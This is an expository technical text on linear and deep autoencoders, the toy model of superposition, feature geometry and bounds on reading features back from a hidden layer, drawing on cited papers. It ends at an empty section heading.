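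A rotation can still mix the units, but the penalty makes it possible to recover the principal directions. It multiplies the reconstruction along each direction by 1 − λ/σ², where σ² is the variance along that direction. In the example, with λ = 1 and the squared error averaged over the data, the network reproduces 96% of the brightness component but only 88% of the slope. If λ exceeded 8, the network would not reproduce the slope at all. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, can separate the directions in the decoder because their factors differ. Kunin and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with nine hidden units. The decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions with separate penalties on the encoder and decoder weights, but not without a penalty.

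Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, recovered the principal directions from trained weights in the same way, although the unregularised loss does not favour them. Kunin and colleagues looked at the code and found that the training had used L2 regularisation, which explained the result. Plaut retracted the theorem after corresponding with them.

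Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed the remaining freedom by giving each hidden unit a penalty of a different size. The loss is then lowest when the unit with the smallest penalty encodes the direction of greatest variance, the unit with the next smallest encodes the second, and so on. Each unit represents a single principal component, with only its sign undetermined. Nested dropout has the same effect because it switches off all hidden units after a randomly chosen position during training, so the early units have to be useful without the later ones.

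Training takes a long time to reach this code. The reconstruction error falls quickly while the network finds the right subspace, then hardly changes while the code slowly rotates to its final orientation, so a flat error curve does not show that the individual units have settled. Convergence gets slower as m grows. Bao and colleagues greatly sped up the second stage by adding a term to the weight update that rotates the code directly.

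Even a unit perfectly aligned with a principal component represents only a direction of high variance, which may not match any property a person would name. If two principal components have equal variance, rotating them together by any angle within their plane gives an equally valid pair.

### A deep autoencoder for digits and news stories

A network with a linear output layer can only produce reconstructions in a flat subspace. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) put several nonlinear layers on each side of the bottleneck. Their network for MNIST digits passed 784 pixels through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units to a code of 30 units, and a mirror-image decoder expanded the code back into pixels. The 30 code units were linear, and the other hidden units had S-shaped activation functions.

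Deep autoencoders were hard to train from random starting weights. Large weights led to poor local minima, and small ones made the gradients in the early layers tiny. Hinton and Salakhutdinov first trained the encoder one layer at a time, treating each pair of neighbouring layers as a Boltzmann machine with no connections within a layer. The activations of each trained layer became the data for the next. They then copied the weights in reverse order to make the decoder, and trained the whole network by backpropagation. Without this layer-by-layer training, a very deep autoencoder for images of curves produced the average of the training images for every input.

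The table gives the average squared error per test image, with the code size in brackets. Logistic PCA is a network with one linear code layer whose outputs pass through an S-shaped function. The rows use different pixel scales, so only errors in the same row are comparable.

| Images | Deep autoencoder | Logistic PCA | Standard PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 1.44 (6) | 7.64 (6), 2.45 (18) | 5.90 (18) |
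| Digits | 3.00 (30) | 8.01 (30) | 13.87 (30) |
| Patches of faces | 126 (30) | not given | 135 (30) |

The gain was smallest for faces. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argue that squared pixel error understates this gain, because the deep network reproduced more of the fine detail that people notice.

For documents, they used 804,414 Reuters news stories. The input for each story was the relative frequencies of the 2,000 most common word stems, and layers of 500, 250 and 125 units reduced this input to a code of ten units. They trained the network on half of the stories without the topic labels. Then they used each story in the other half as a query, retrieved the stories whose codes had the highest cosine similarity to the query's code, and counted how many were in the same class as the query. The autoencoder clearly outperformed latent semantic analysis, a retrieval method based on PCA. It also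 outperformed it on a smaller collection of newsgroup posts, with codes of both two and ten units.

### What the nonlinear layers add

The improvement is easiest to see with the curve images. Three random points in the plane determined each curve, so six numbers describe it completely. Moving one point shifts the ink to different pixels, so the pixel values depend on the six numbers in a highly nonlinear way. The images therefore lie on a curved six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of pixels, and a flat subspace needs many more dimensions to come close to all of them. A nonlinear decoder can follow the surface, and a nonlinear encoder can compute an image's position on it. A nonlinear encoder would not help if the decoder were linear, because Bourlard and Kamp's result would still apply, however many layers the encoder had.

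One-hot patterns are an extreme case. A hundred equally frequent ones have 99 principal components of equal variance, so a linear autoencoder with ten hidden units keeps only about a tenth of the variance. A nonlinear decoder can reconstruct all hundred patterns from a single hidden unit if the unit's value is precise enough.

Depth made less difference than nonlinearity. On the curves, an encoder with layers of 100, 50 and 25 units before the code did only slightly better than one with a single layer of 108 units, which had about the same number of weights. The advantage disappeared in larger networks.

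The individual units of a deep code are no easier to interpret than those of a linear one. Because the code units are linear and the next layer starts with a weighted sum, we can multiply the last encoder weights and biases by any invertible matrix C, and the first decoder weights by C⁻¹, without changing any reconstruction. The nonlinear layers allow still more freedom, since the encoder could also transform the code nonlinearly and the decoder could reverse it. Hinton and Salakhutdinov assessed the code as a whole, through reconstructions, similarities between documents, and plots of two-unit codes. In such a plot, each digit class occupies a region of the plane, and neither axis needs to represent a particular feature.

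### Distributed codes without sparsity or superposition

After ordinary training, a linear autoencoder usually spreads each principal component over many hidden units. This is not superposition, because a layer of m units keeps only m components and drops the rest.

The code also does not depend on sparse features. A linear autoencoder's squared error depends only on the variances and correlations of the data. A feature that is rarely active but strong can have the same variance as one that is always active and weak, and if their correlations also match, the network encodes them the same way. In the three-pixel example, brightness and slope are nonzero in almost every patch. The deep network for curves did not need sparsity either, because its six code units had to carry six numbers that vary from one image to the next. Sparsity starts to matter when a nonlinear output can suppress small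 amounts of interference, which can make it worthwhile to store more than m features.

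## The toy model of superposition

A bottleneck of m units with a linear readout can do no better than keep m directions and drop the rest. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the output of a linear autoencoder and trained it on sparse features. The network then stored more than m features, along overlapping directions.

### One ReLU after a linear bottleneck

The input x lists the values of d features. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and an inactive one is 0. The network computes

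h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b is a list of d biases. Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Output i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + (the sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ over all other features j) + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training minimises the average of

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + I_d(x_d − x′_d)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

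The output layer reuses the encoder's weights, an arrangement known as tied weights. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post about the model, justifies this by noting that Wᵀ would undo W exactly if the feature directions had length 1 and were at right angles, and should come close if they are nearly at right angles. This argument would fail if the hidden layer had a ReLU or bias, so the model has neither. Tied weights also make a trained network easy to inspect, because the d-by-d matrix WᵀW and the biases determine its output for every input. The diagonal of WᵀW shows how strongly the network represents each feature, the other entries show interference between features, and a row of zeros marks a dropped feature.

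Rotating all the feature directions together leaves WᵀW unchanged. The hidden units therefore have no preferred axes, and the model does not determine which features would share a neuron.

In the first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five hidden units, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network represented only the five most important features, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. When features were active less often, it represented more of them. The less important features began to share dimensions first, usually in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The most important features shared dimensions only when features were sparser still.

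### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand, in which two features share one hidden unit and each feature is either on (1) or off (0). If the features' directions are +1 and −1, the hidden code is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Active features | Hidden code | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
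| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². If it stored only the first feature and always output 0 for the second, the error would be p. Sharing is better whenever p is below ½, and at p = 0.1 it reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02. A bias can lower the error from dropping the second feature to p(1 − p) by setting its output to the feature's average value, p. Sharing is then better only when p is below ⅓.

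To measure how well a readout recovers one feature, we can compare its error with the feature's variance, p(1 − p). The ReLU readout makes an error of p² per feature, so the share of the variance it explains is

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

A linear readout of the same code can explain at most half the variance of x₁, whatever the value of p. The variance of h is the sum of the two features' variances, and only half of it comes from the first feature, so the squared correlation between x₁ and h is ½. Sparsity doesn't help because the readout makes an error even when only the second feature is active. As p falls, these errors become rarer in proportion to p, but the variance of x₁ shrinks at the same rate. The ReLU removes these errors and leaves only those that occur when both features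 are active, which become rarer in proportion to p². As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score for a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing from the code.

### Three features in a plane

With two hidden units, three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two directions is then −½. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the weighted sums at the three outputs are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, so the network exactly recovers any feature that is active alone, whatever its value.

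If two features are on with value 1, each reduces the other's sum by ½, and the output is (½, ½, 0). The right features are on in the output, but at half their original values. If all three are on with value 1, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no features are on, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this collision by assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. A dark red, (⅓, 0, 0), then gets the same code as a medium salmon, (1, ⅔, ⅔), because adding the same amount of all three colours does not change the code. If at most two colours can be present, every code corresponds to exactly one mixture. The code then keeps all the information even where the ReLU readout halves the values, and a readout that first identified which two colours were present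 could recover the original values.

For on-off features, exactly two of the three are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), giving an error of ½, and all three are active with probability p³, giving an error of 3. The triangle's average error is therefore 1.5p²(1 + p). The same two dimensions could instead store one feature along the first and the other two in opposite directions along the second, with an average error of 2p². The triangle is better when p is below ⅓, so the best arrangement can depend on sparsity even when every option stores all three features.

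### When a feature is dropped, shared or given its own dimension

Elhage and colleagues mapped these choices in a phase diagram, a chart of which solution is best under which conditions. They trained networks with two features and one hidden unit, varying the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The networks dropped the second feature, stored both features in the hidden unit, or stored only the second.

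A short calculation shows where the boundaries should lie if the shared weights are exactly 1 and −1 and the pair has no bias. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages ⅙ for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a pair costs p²(1 + I)/6, where I is the importance of the second feature relative to the first. Dropping the second feature and outputting its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, sharing is cheaper when

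p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The limit is 0.57 for two equally important features, 0.44 if the second is half as important, and 0.16 if it is a tenth as important. The same limits apply if the first feature is the less important one. The more the two features differ in importance, the sparser they must be for sharing to help.

At a boundary, the two solutions have the same loss but very different weights, so the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it in both their calculations and their trained networks. They found similar regions with three features in two dimensions, although that calculation compared only solutions with a dropped feature or an opposite pair and left out the triangle.

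In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for two features in a version of the model without biases and found another region. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights are both close to 1/√2, so the network outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each. If both are always active, this gives an error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one of them. A bias equal to the dropped feature's mean would also reduce the 1/3 to 1/12, so averaging does better in this case only because the model has no bias.

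### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When p is very small, almost every non-empty input has a single active feature, so the loss depends mostly on how well the network handles one feature at a time. Negative interference then adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU removes it. Directions avoid positive interference if they are all at least 90 degrees apart, and at most 2m such directions fit in m dimensions. Opposite pairs reach this limit, which probably helps explain why they are so common.

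Storing more than two features per dimension causes positive interference. In a regular pentagon of directions with length 1, an active feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the sum for each of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.81 from the other two. A negative bias can cancel the 0.31, but it also reduces the active feature's own output, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. A squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 recover any single on-off feature exactly. For graded features, the same settings would reduce a value of 0.5 to 0.28 and any value below 0.31 to zero. Training therefore has to balance leftover interference against distorted values. Elhage and colleagues found pentagons with slightly negative biases and direction lengths that compensated for them.

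They measure how much of the hidden layer a feature has to itself by its feature dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / (the sum of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i),

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features project onto the direction of feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. In an opposite pair, each feature projects fully onto the other's direction, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a pentagon,

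D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 1/2.5 = ⅖.

Five features with ⅖ of a dimension each add up to the two dimensions of the plane.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

All these arrangements appeared in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units. As the features became sparser, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed close to ½ over a wide range of sparsity rather than falling smoothly, while individual features clustered at the fractions in the table. The 30-dimensional layer had largely divided into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each with its own arrangement and no interference from the others. For example, five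 features in three dimensions formed a triangle, with a dimensionality of ⅔ per feature, and an opposite pair along the remaining axis, with ½ per feature, rather than ⅗ each.

During training, features jumped from one of these fractions to another, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. The shapes also depended on differences between features. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it. Making it rarer drew them closer, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. The two-dimensional networks were hard to optimise, so the researchers trained each one several times and kept the best result. They thought there was a good chance that such tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

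### Dividing capacity between features

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat the same fraction as a resource, which they call capacity. They prove that the features' capacities add up to at most m, so giving one feature more can mean giving another less. When the loss is as low as possible, features that share dimensions must all benefit equally from a little more capacity, because otherwise moving some from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if it would still benefit more than the others at a capacity of 1, and nothing if it would benefit less even at 0.

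To calculate these benefits, Scherlis and colleagues used a simpler network that produces a single number. The target is a weighted sum of squared features, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network outputs ‖Wx‖² plus a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is

(κ − 1) × (the sum of (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² over all features) + 2 × (the sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over all ordered pairs of different features).

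Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. The first part of the error comes from giving features the wrong weight. The second comes from interference, which adds products of different features that the target does not contain.

At κ = 3, both parts have a factor of 2, and the error measures how far WᵀW is from a diagonal matrix of the importances. The best approximation with m dimensions keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, as principal component analysis would. Below 3, interference adds relatively more to the error, and the result is the same. Above 3, getting the weights right matters more than avoiding interference, and features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The network gives a full dimension to features with vᵢ above a cut-off λ, chosen so that the capacities add up to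 m, and drops those with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1). These limits are equal at κ = 3, so no features share dimensions there.

Suppose a network has three dimensions in which to represent six features. Each feature is active with probability 0.2, and its values when active are spread evenly over positive and negative numbers, which gives it a kurtosis of 9. If five of the features are equally important, the network drops the sixth when it is less than 0.36 times as important as the others, and gives it a dimension of its own when it is more than 1.82 times as important. Between these limits, the sixth feature's capacity rises smoothly with its importance, without a jump like the one in Elhage and colleagues' phase diagram.

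Sparsity raises kurtosis, but the threshold of 3 does not correspond to a single value of p. If a feature has kurtosis K when active and is active with probability p, its overall kurtosis is K/p. Uniformly distributed values therefore cross the threshold when p falls below 0.6, and values of exactly +1 or −1 cross it when p falls below ⅓. Normally distributed values start at 3, so any sparsity is enough. The threshold applies to this quadratic network but not to the ReLU autoencoder, whose features have a positive mean and whose outputs each have their own error.

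Scherlis and colleagues also trained both a ReLU autoencoder and a quadratic network. Both had regions where features were dropped, shared or given a full dimension, but the ReLU autoencoder had a large area where capacity stayed near ½, as it would if features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. In the quadratic network, all the features that shared space formed one large group. A code is easier to interpret when features share space in small groups, because a suitable choice of axes lets each axis mix only a few of them, whereas in one large group every axis mixes many.

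### From partial to full representation

In the pentagon and the other small shapes, only a few features share each subspace. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 statistically identical and equally important features, with 50 active on average. At small widths, the features still split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with lengths near zero. As the width m grew, more features joined the first group until the network represented all 10,000. Even the narrowest networks represented more than m features, so superposition occurred both before and after this transition.

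Dropping a feature causes an error that does not depend on m. Representing it causes interference, which increases with the number of other active features and decreases as the layer gets wider. Guo and colleagues estimated the width at which the two costs balance. They assumed that all represented features have equally long directions with as little overlap as geometry allows, and treated the interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. If E features are active on average, the critical width grows in proportion to

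E log(d/E).

With d = 10,000 possible features and E = 50 active ones, doubling d raises this quantity by only 13%, while doubling E raises it by 74%. The required layer width therefore depends mainly on how many features are active at once.

Far below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features, grows in proportion to E, and hardly changes with m. Far above it, the loss comes from interference, falls as 1/m, and grows roughly with the square of E. The trained networks followed these trends closely, but the derivation is an approximation, not a proof.

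The approximation was less accurate when some features were more frequent than others. In the experiments, the network represented frequent features first and gave them more space. Representing all the features then required a wider layer, but the loss was lower than for equally frequent features with the same average number active. The original estimate predicted no change in the loss at large widths, because it was based on all features receiving equal space. Guo and colleagues added a correction for the unequal shares, which is accurate only for small differences in frequency.

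### Proved bounds on the loss

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how much superposition can lower the loss of a closely related network. This network keeps the tied weights but omits the bias, lets features take positive and negative values symmetrically, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. Cubing also suppresses interference, since it leaves 1 unchanged but turns 0.3 into 0.027.

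They measure a network's gain, the amount by which its error falls below that of always outputting zero. With linear outputs, or with directions at right angles, the best possible gain is proportional to pm. For a power q and more than m^q features, the best gain with superposition is, up to constant factors,

at least the smaller of pm^q and mp^(1/q), and at most pm^q.

Cubing a weighted sum of m activations gives a weighted sum of products of three activations, and there are m³ ordered ways to choose the three. A cubic readout of m units can therefore do no better than a linear readout of m³ numbers, which gives the upper bound.

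The two bounds match when p is below about 1/m^q, meaning that at most about one of m^q features is active at a time. For ten hidden units and a cube (q = 3), this threshold is about 0.001. Below it, the gain is on the order of 1,000p, compared with 10p for a code without overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also prove that when values follow a distribution such as the normal distribution, the gain never exceeds a constant times m, regardless of the number of features. The bounds differ between the sparse and dense extremes, and simulations with 10 and 15 hidden units did not settle which bound is closer to the actual gain.

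Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the ReLU and the bias but set an easier goal. For on-off features, the outputs must be positive, of any size, for exactly the active features. The triangle with two active features passes this test, although its squared error is not zero. They prove that if the directions are well spread, a network with a suitable negative bias passes with high probability on random inputs with up to about m/log d active features. To guarantee that it passes for every combination, the number of active features has to stay below a limit of order √m. This limit is lower because all the interference adds up in the worst combinations, while much of it cancels in random ones. In their proofs the bias is small, negative and about the same for every feature, like the biases learned by minimising squared error.

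### Changing the features, the loss or the readout

Storing two features in opposite directions works only because the features are never negative. If x₁ could be −1, it would produce the same hidden code as x₂ = 1, and no readout could tell the two apart. The odd powers in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's network suppress small interference of either sign, but they cannot recover signed features stored as an opposite pair. The specific shapes also depend on the features being independent and similar in frequency and importance, and correlations between features change the shapes.

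The loss also matters. Under squared error, a negative bias must be weak enough not to distort the values of active features, but a test of which features are active does not penalize this distortion. Importance weights act only through the loss, since they change neither the input nor what a given code can convey. The quadratic network's single large group shows that even the general form of the arrangement can change with the task.

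Tied weights restrict the readout, but separate weights don't always give a very different result. For a pentagon of unit-length directions and a linear output, Shi and colleagues' formulas give a tied readout an error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature, and the best separate readout an error of 3 times. Shortening all five directions to a length of 0.63 lowers the tied readout's error to 3 times the variance too, so the difference comes from both tying the weights and fixing the lengths. Neither readout does better than storing two features and dropping three. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis by Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger of a network with separate encoder and decoder weights. In the limit of large networks, the analysis gave much the same pattern as tied weights, with equal signals for all features and small interference that averaged zero.

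Feature dimensionality measures interference only if the readout is tied, meaning that each feature is read along the same direction that encodes it. For example, separate probes can read the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) without interference, yet these directions have dimensionalities of only 0.5 and 0.8.

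## How many features can be read back from a hidden layer

Whether a layer of 4,096 units can hold 65,536 features depends on the kind of readout, the largest number k of features active at once, the allowed error, and whether the readout must succeed on every input with up to k active features or only on most of them. When the toy model stores two sparse features in opposite directions, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of each feature's variance, but a linear readout recovers at most half.

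A linear readout of feature i is the signal fᵢ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ plus interference terms fⱼ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ from the other active features. If we scale the probe bᵢ so that ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ = 1, the signal equals the feature's value and the interference is the only error. The size of that error depends on how large the products ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ are and how they add up.

### The smallest possible overlap

In 1974, L. R. Welch proved a limit on how well signals that share a communication channel can avoid one another. Applied to a hidden layer, it concerns d feature directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d > m. The largest overlap |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| between two different directions is at least

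√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009) give a short proof of the Welch bound in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*. It uses a d-by-d table of the inner products between the d directions. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to d, and so do the table's eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least d²/m, the value it takes when m of them equal d/m. The squared entries of the table have the same sum. The diagonal contributes d, so the squares of the d(d − 1) overlaps off the diagonal add up to at least d²/m − d. Dividing by d(d − 1) shows that the average squared overlap is at least the square of the Welch bound. The largest squared overlap cannot be below the average, so the largest overlap is at least the Welch bound.

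For m = 4,096 and d = 65,536, the bound is √(61,440 / (4,096 × 65,535)), or about 0.015, so at least one pair of directions must be about 0.9 degrees or more from a right angle. As d grows, the bound approaches 1/√m, which is 0.0156 here.

When d is very large, the bound understates how much the directions must overlap. According to *Two are better than one* (2011), no set of more than m² directions can reach it, and for any fixed overlap below ½, the number of directions can grow at most exponentially with m. The pentagon from the toy model has five directions in two dimensions, one more than m². It misses the bound of 0.61 because its overlaps are unequal, at 0.31 and 0.81, even though their average square is as low as possible.

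*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same bound holds with separate probes. It applies to the largest interference term |⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩|, provided that every ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ is 1. Without this condition, we could make the interference as small as we like by shrinking the probes, but the signal would shrink too.

### Interference from twenty active features

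Suppose 20 features are active with value 1, and every overlap in the layer has the minimum size of 0.015. In the worst case, all 20 shift the readout of an inactive feature in the same direction, so the readout is 20 × 0.015 = 0.30 instead of 0. If the signs of the overlaps are random, most of the interference cancels, and its typical size is √20 × 0.015, or about 0.07.

Random directions do about as well on typical inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the distribution of the readouts when each feature's direction is also used as its probe. Readouts of inactive features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about √(k/m), which is again 0.07. Readouts of active features have a mean of 1 and nearly the same standard deviation. A threshold of ½ is about seven standard deviations from both means, so it should classify all 65,536 features correctly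 except on about one input in ten million, or fewer.

The worst case for random directions is much worse. Among 65,535 other features, the 20 that overlap most with a given feature have overlaps of about 0.06 each. If only those 20 are active, the given feature's readout is about 1.2 even though it is inactive, which is higher than the normal readout for an active feature. Those 20 would almost never be active together if features were independent, but in real data some features tend to occur together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because each makes the other more likely. The overlap helps the readout when both are present but hurts it when only one is, as in a text that mentions Christmas in July.

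### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be to rule out the bad cases. The encoder and the readout can be designed together, but the readout is a single linear map. For every input with at most k active features, with values between −1 and 1, it must recover each feature to within ε. For a fixed ε, they proved that a width of order k² log d is enough, and that a width of order

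(k²/log k) × log(d/k)

is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number.

The proof that k² log d is enough uses random directions. Each of a direction's m coordinates is +1/√m or −1/√m, chosen by a coin flip, and the same vector serves as the probe. Every direction then has length 1, and the overlap between two of them is an average of m random signs, typically about 1/√m. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features cannot cause more than ε of interference. Making 1/√m smaller than ε/k requires m to exceed k²/ε², and the logarithm comes from requiring this of all pairs at once. In Garg and colleagues' calculation, a suitable set of directions exists once m exceeds

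4k² ln(d)/ε².

With k = 20 and ε = ½, this is 6,400 ln(d). For 65,536 features it comes to about 71,000 units, which is more than giving every feature its own unit would take. For a billion features it is about 133,000 units, and for a trillion about 177,000. The construction only saves units when the number of features is very large compared with k².

Garg and colleagues prove that a narrower layer must fail by looking at the d-by-d table of products ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the readout to work on single features. Noga Alon proved that such a table must have high rank if all its off-diagonal entries are tiny. So if m is too small, at least one pair of features must interfere by more than ε/k.

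One such pair is not enough to break the readout, so the proof applies the theorem to every group of about d/(4k) features. Each group must contain an interfering pair. These pairs can be represented as a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Since every group of this size contains a line, Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many lines. Some probe must then receive interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of them push its output in the same direction, and an input that activates those k causes an error of more than ε. The argument works only if d exceeds 5k³/ε², which is 160,000 in the example with 20 active features.

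For features that are either on or off, adding a bias and a ReLU does not change this result much. If the ReLU's output separates "on" from "off" on every input, so does a threshold on the weighted sum before the ReLU. This is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU made the recovered values more accurate on average over mostly sparse inputs.

The theorem limits the products of probes and feature directions, not the overlaps among the feature directions themselves. Garg and colleagues show that all the feature directions can even be nearly parallel. Take nearly perpendicular vectors c₁, c₂, … and two more, u and v, that are nearly perpendicular to these and to each other. Then set

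wᵢ = cᵢ + λu and bᵢ = cᵢ + λv.

For large λ, every feature points almost along u and every probe almost along v. If the layer is somewhat wider, the products ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ are still close to 1 for i = j and close to 0 otherwise. This requires long vectors, because if the features and probes all have lengths close to 1, each probe must nearly match its own feature, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

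### When most inputs are enough

The k² comes from the requirement to handle every combination of active features. Vompa instead considers any one set of k features, chosen without regard to their random directions. Interference then adds up like √k rather than k, so a width of order k log d is enough. Without noise, the readout recovers every feature to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, if

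m ≥ 2k ln(2d/δ)/ε².

For 20 active features, an error of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 2,600 units for 65,536 features and 4,200 for a billion. The same linear readout can therefore work for nearly all sets of 20 features, even in a layer far too narrow to guarantee that it works for every set.

### Sparse optimisation

A nonlinear readout can recover the features of every sparse input from a much narrower layer than a linear readout needs. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the hidden code h = Wf is a set of m measurements of d unknown feature values. Many lists of values can produce the same h. Basis pursuit picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero entries.

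In the toy model's triangle of directions, adding the same number t to all three feature values leaves h unchanged. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t). The method picks the candidate with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are active, each with value 1, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the method wrongly picks (0, 0, −1). If features are required to be nonnegative, it correctly picks (1, 1, 0). The ReLU readout of the same code gave (½, ½, 0).

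With a suitable encoder, a width of order k log(d/k) lets basis pursuit exactly recover every input with at most k active features. An encoder W is suitable if it has the restricted isometry property, which means that for every list z with at most 2k nonzero values, the squared length of Wz is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of z. Vompa cites a proof that recovery works if δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. The condition involves 2k values because the difference between two inputs with k active features can have up to 2k. If W mapped such a difference to zero, the two inputs would have the same code and no readout could tell them apart.

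Random encoders that are wide enough have this property with high probability. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping each pair of directions well apart is not enough, since the triangle's directions are as far apart as possible and still add up to zero. Small pairwise overlaps alone guarantee recovery only for k up to the order of √m, which is 64 for a layer of 4,096 units.

| Readout | Must succeed on | Sufficient width |
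|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every input with k active features | Order k² log d (and nearly k² is necessary) |
| One linear map, random directions | Most inputs with k active features | Order k log d |
| Sparse optimisation, suitable encoder | Every input with k active features | Order k log(d/k), with exact values |

Basis pursuit requires W and has to solve a new optimisation problem for each input. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) apply the k log(d/k) formula to networks with widths of 300, 768 and 4,096, but they note that assuming W is known is unrealistic for these networks. Finding unknown feature directions is a separate problem. Their curves also leave out the constant in front of the formula, so the curves show how the limit scales but not its value for a particular network.

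### What a failed probe can miss

Researchers often judge a linear probe by the share of a feature's variance that it explains. If all 65,536 features have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the best linear readouts of 4,096 units explain on average at most 4,096/65,536, or about 6%, of a feature's variance. This follows from a bound that Shi and colleagues derive, and it holds however sparse the features are. Yet when 20 features are active and the feature directions are random, applying a threshold of ½ to a linear readout detects each feature almost perfectly.

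Both results describe the same code. With 20 on-off features active at a time, each feature is on for only 0.03% of inputs, so its variance is about 0.0003. The variance of the interference is 20/4,096, or about 0.005, which is about sixteen times as large. The threshold ignores this small interference, but a score based on squared error counts it on every input, so the score is low even though the code contains the feature.

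Linear probes can fail even with thresholds. When m is well above k log(d/k) but well below k², sparse optimisation can recover every input from some encoders, but no set of thresholded linear probes classifies every feature correctly on every input. Vompa argues that the usual encoder of a sparse autoencoder, which takes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU or keeps the largest values, has the same limits as a linear readout. Better procedures make a first estimate, subtract what it explains from the hidden code, and use the remainder to correct the estimate. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can carry out such procedures. A later part of a network might therefore use features that a one-step readout misses, though the proof does not show that trained models do this.

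### Whether training finds such codes

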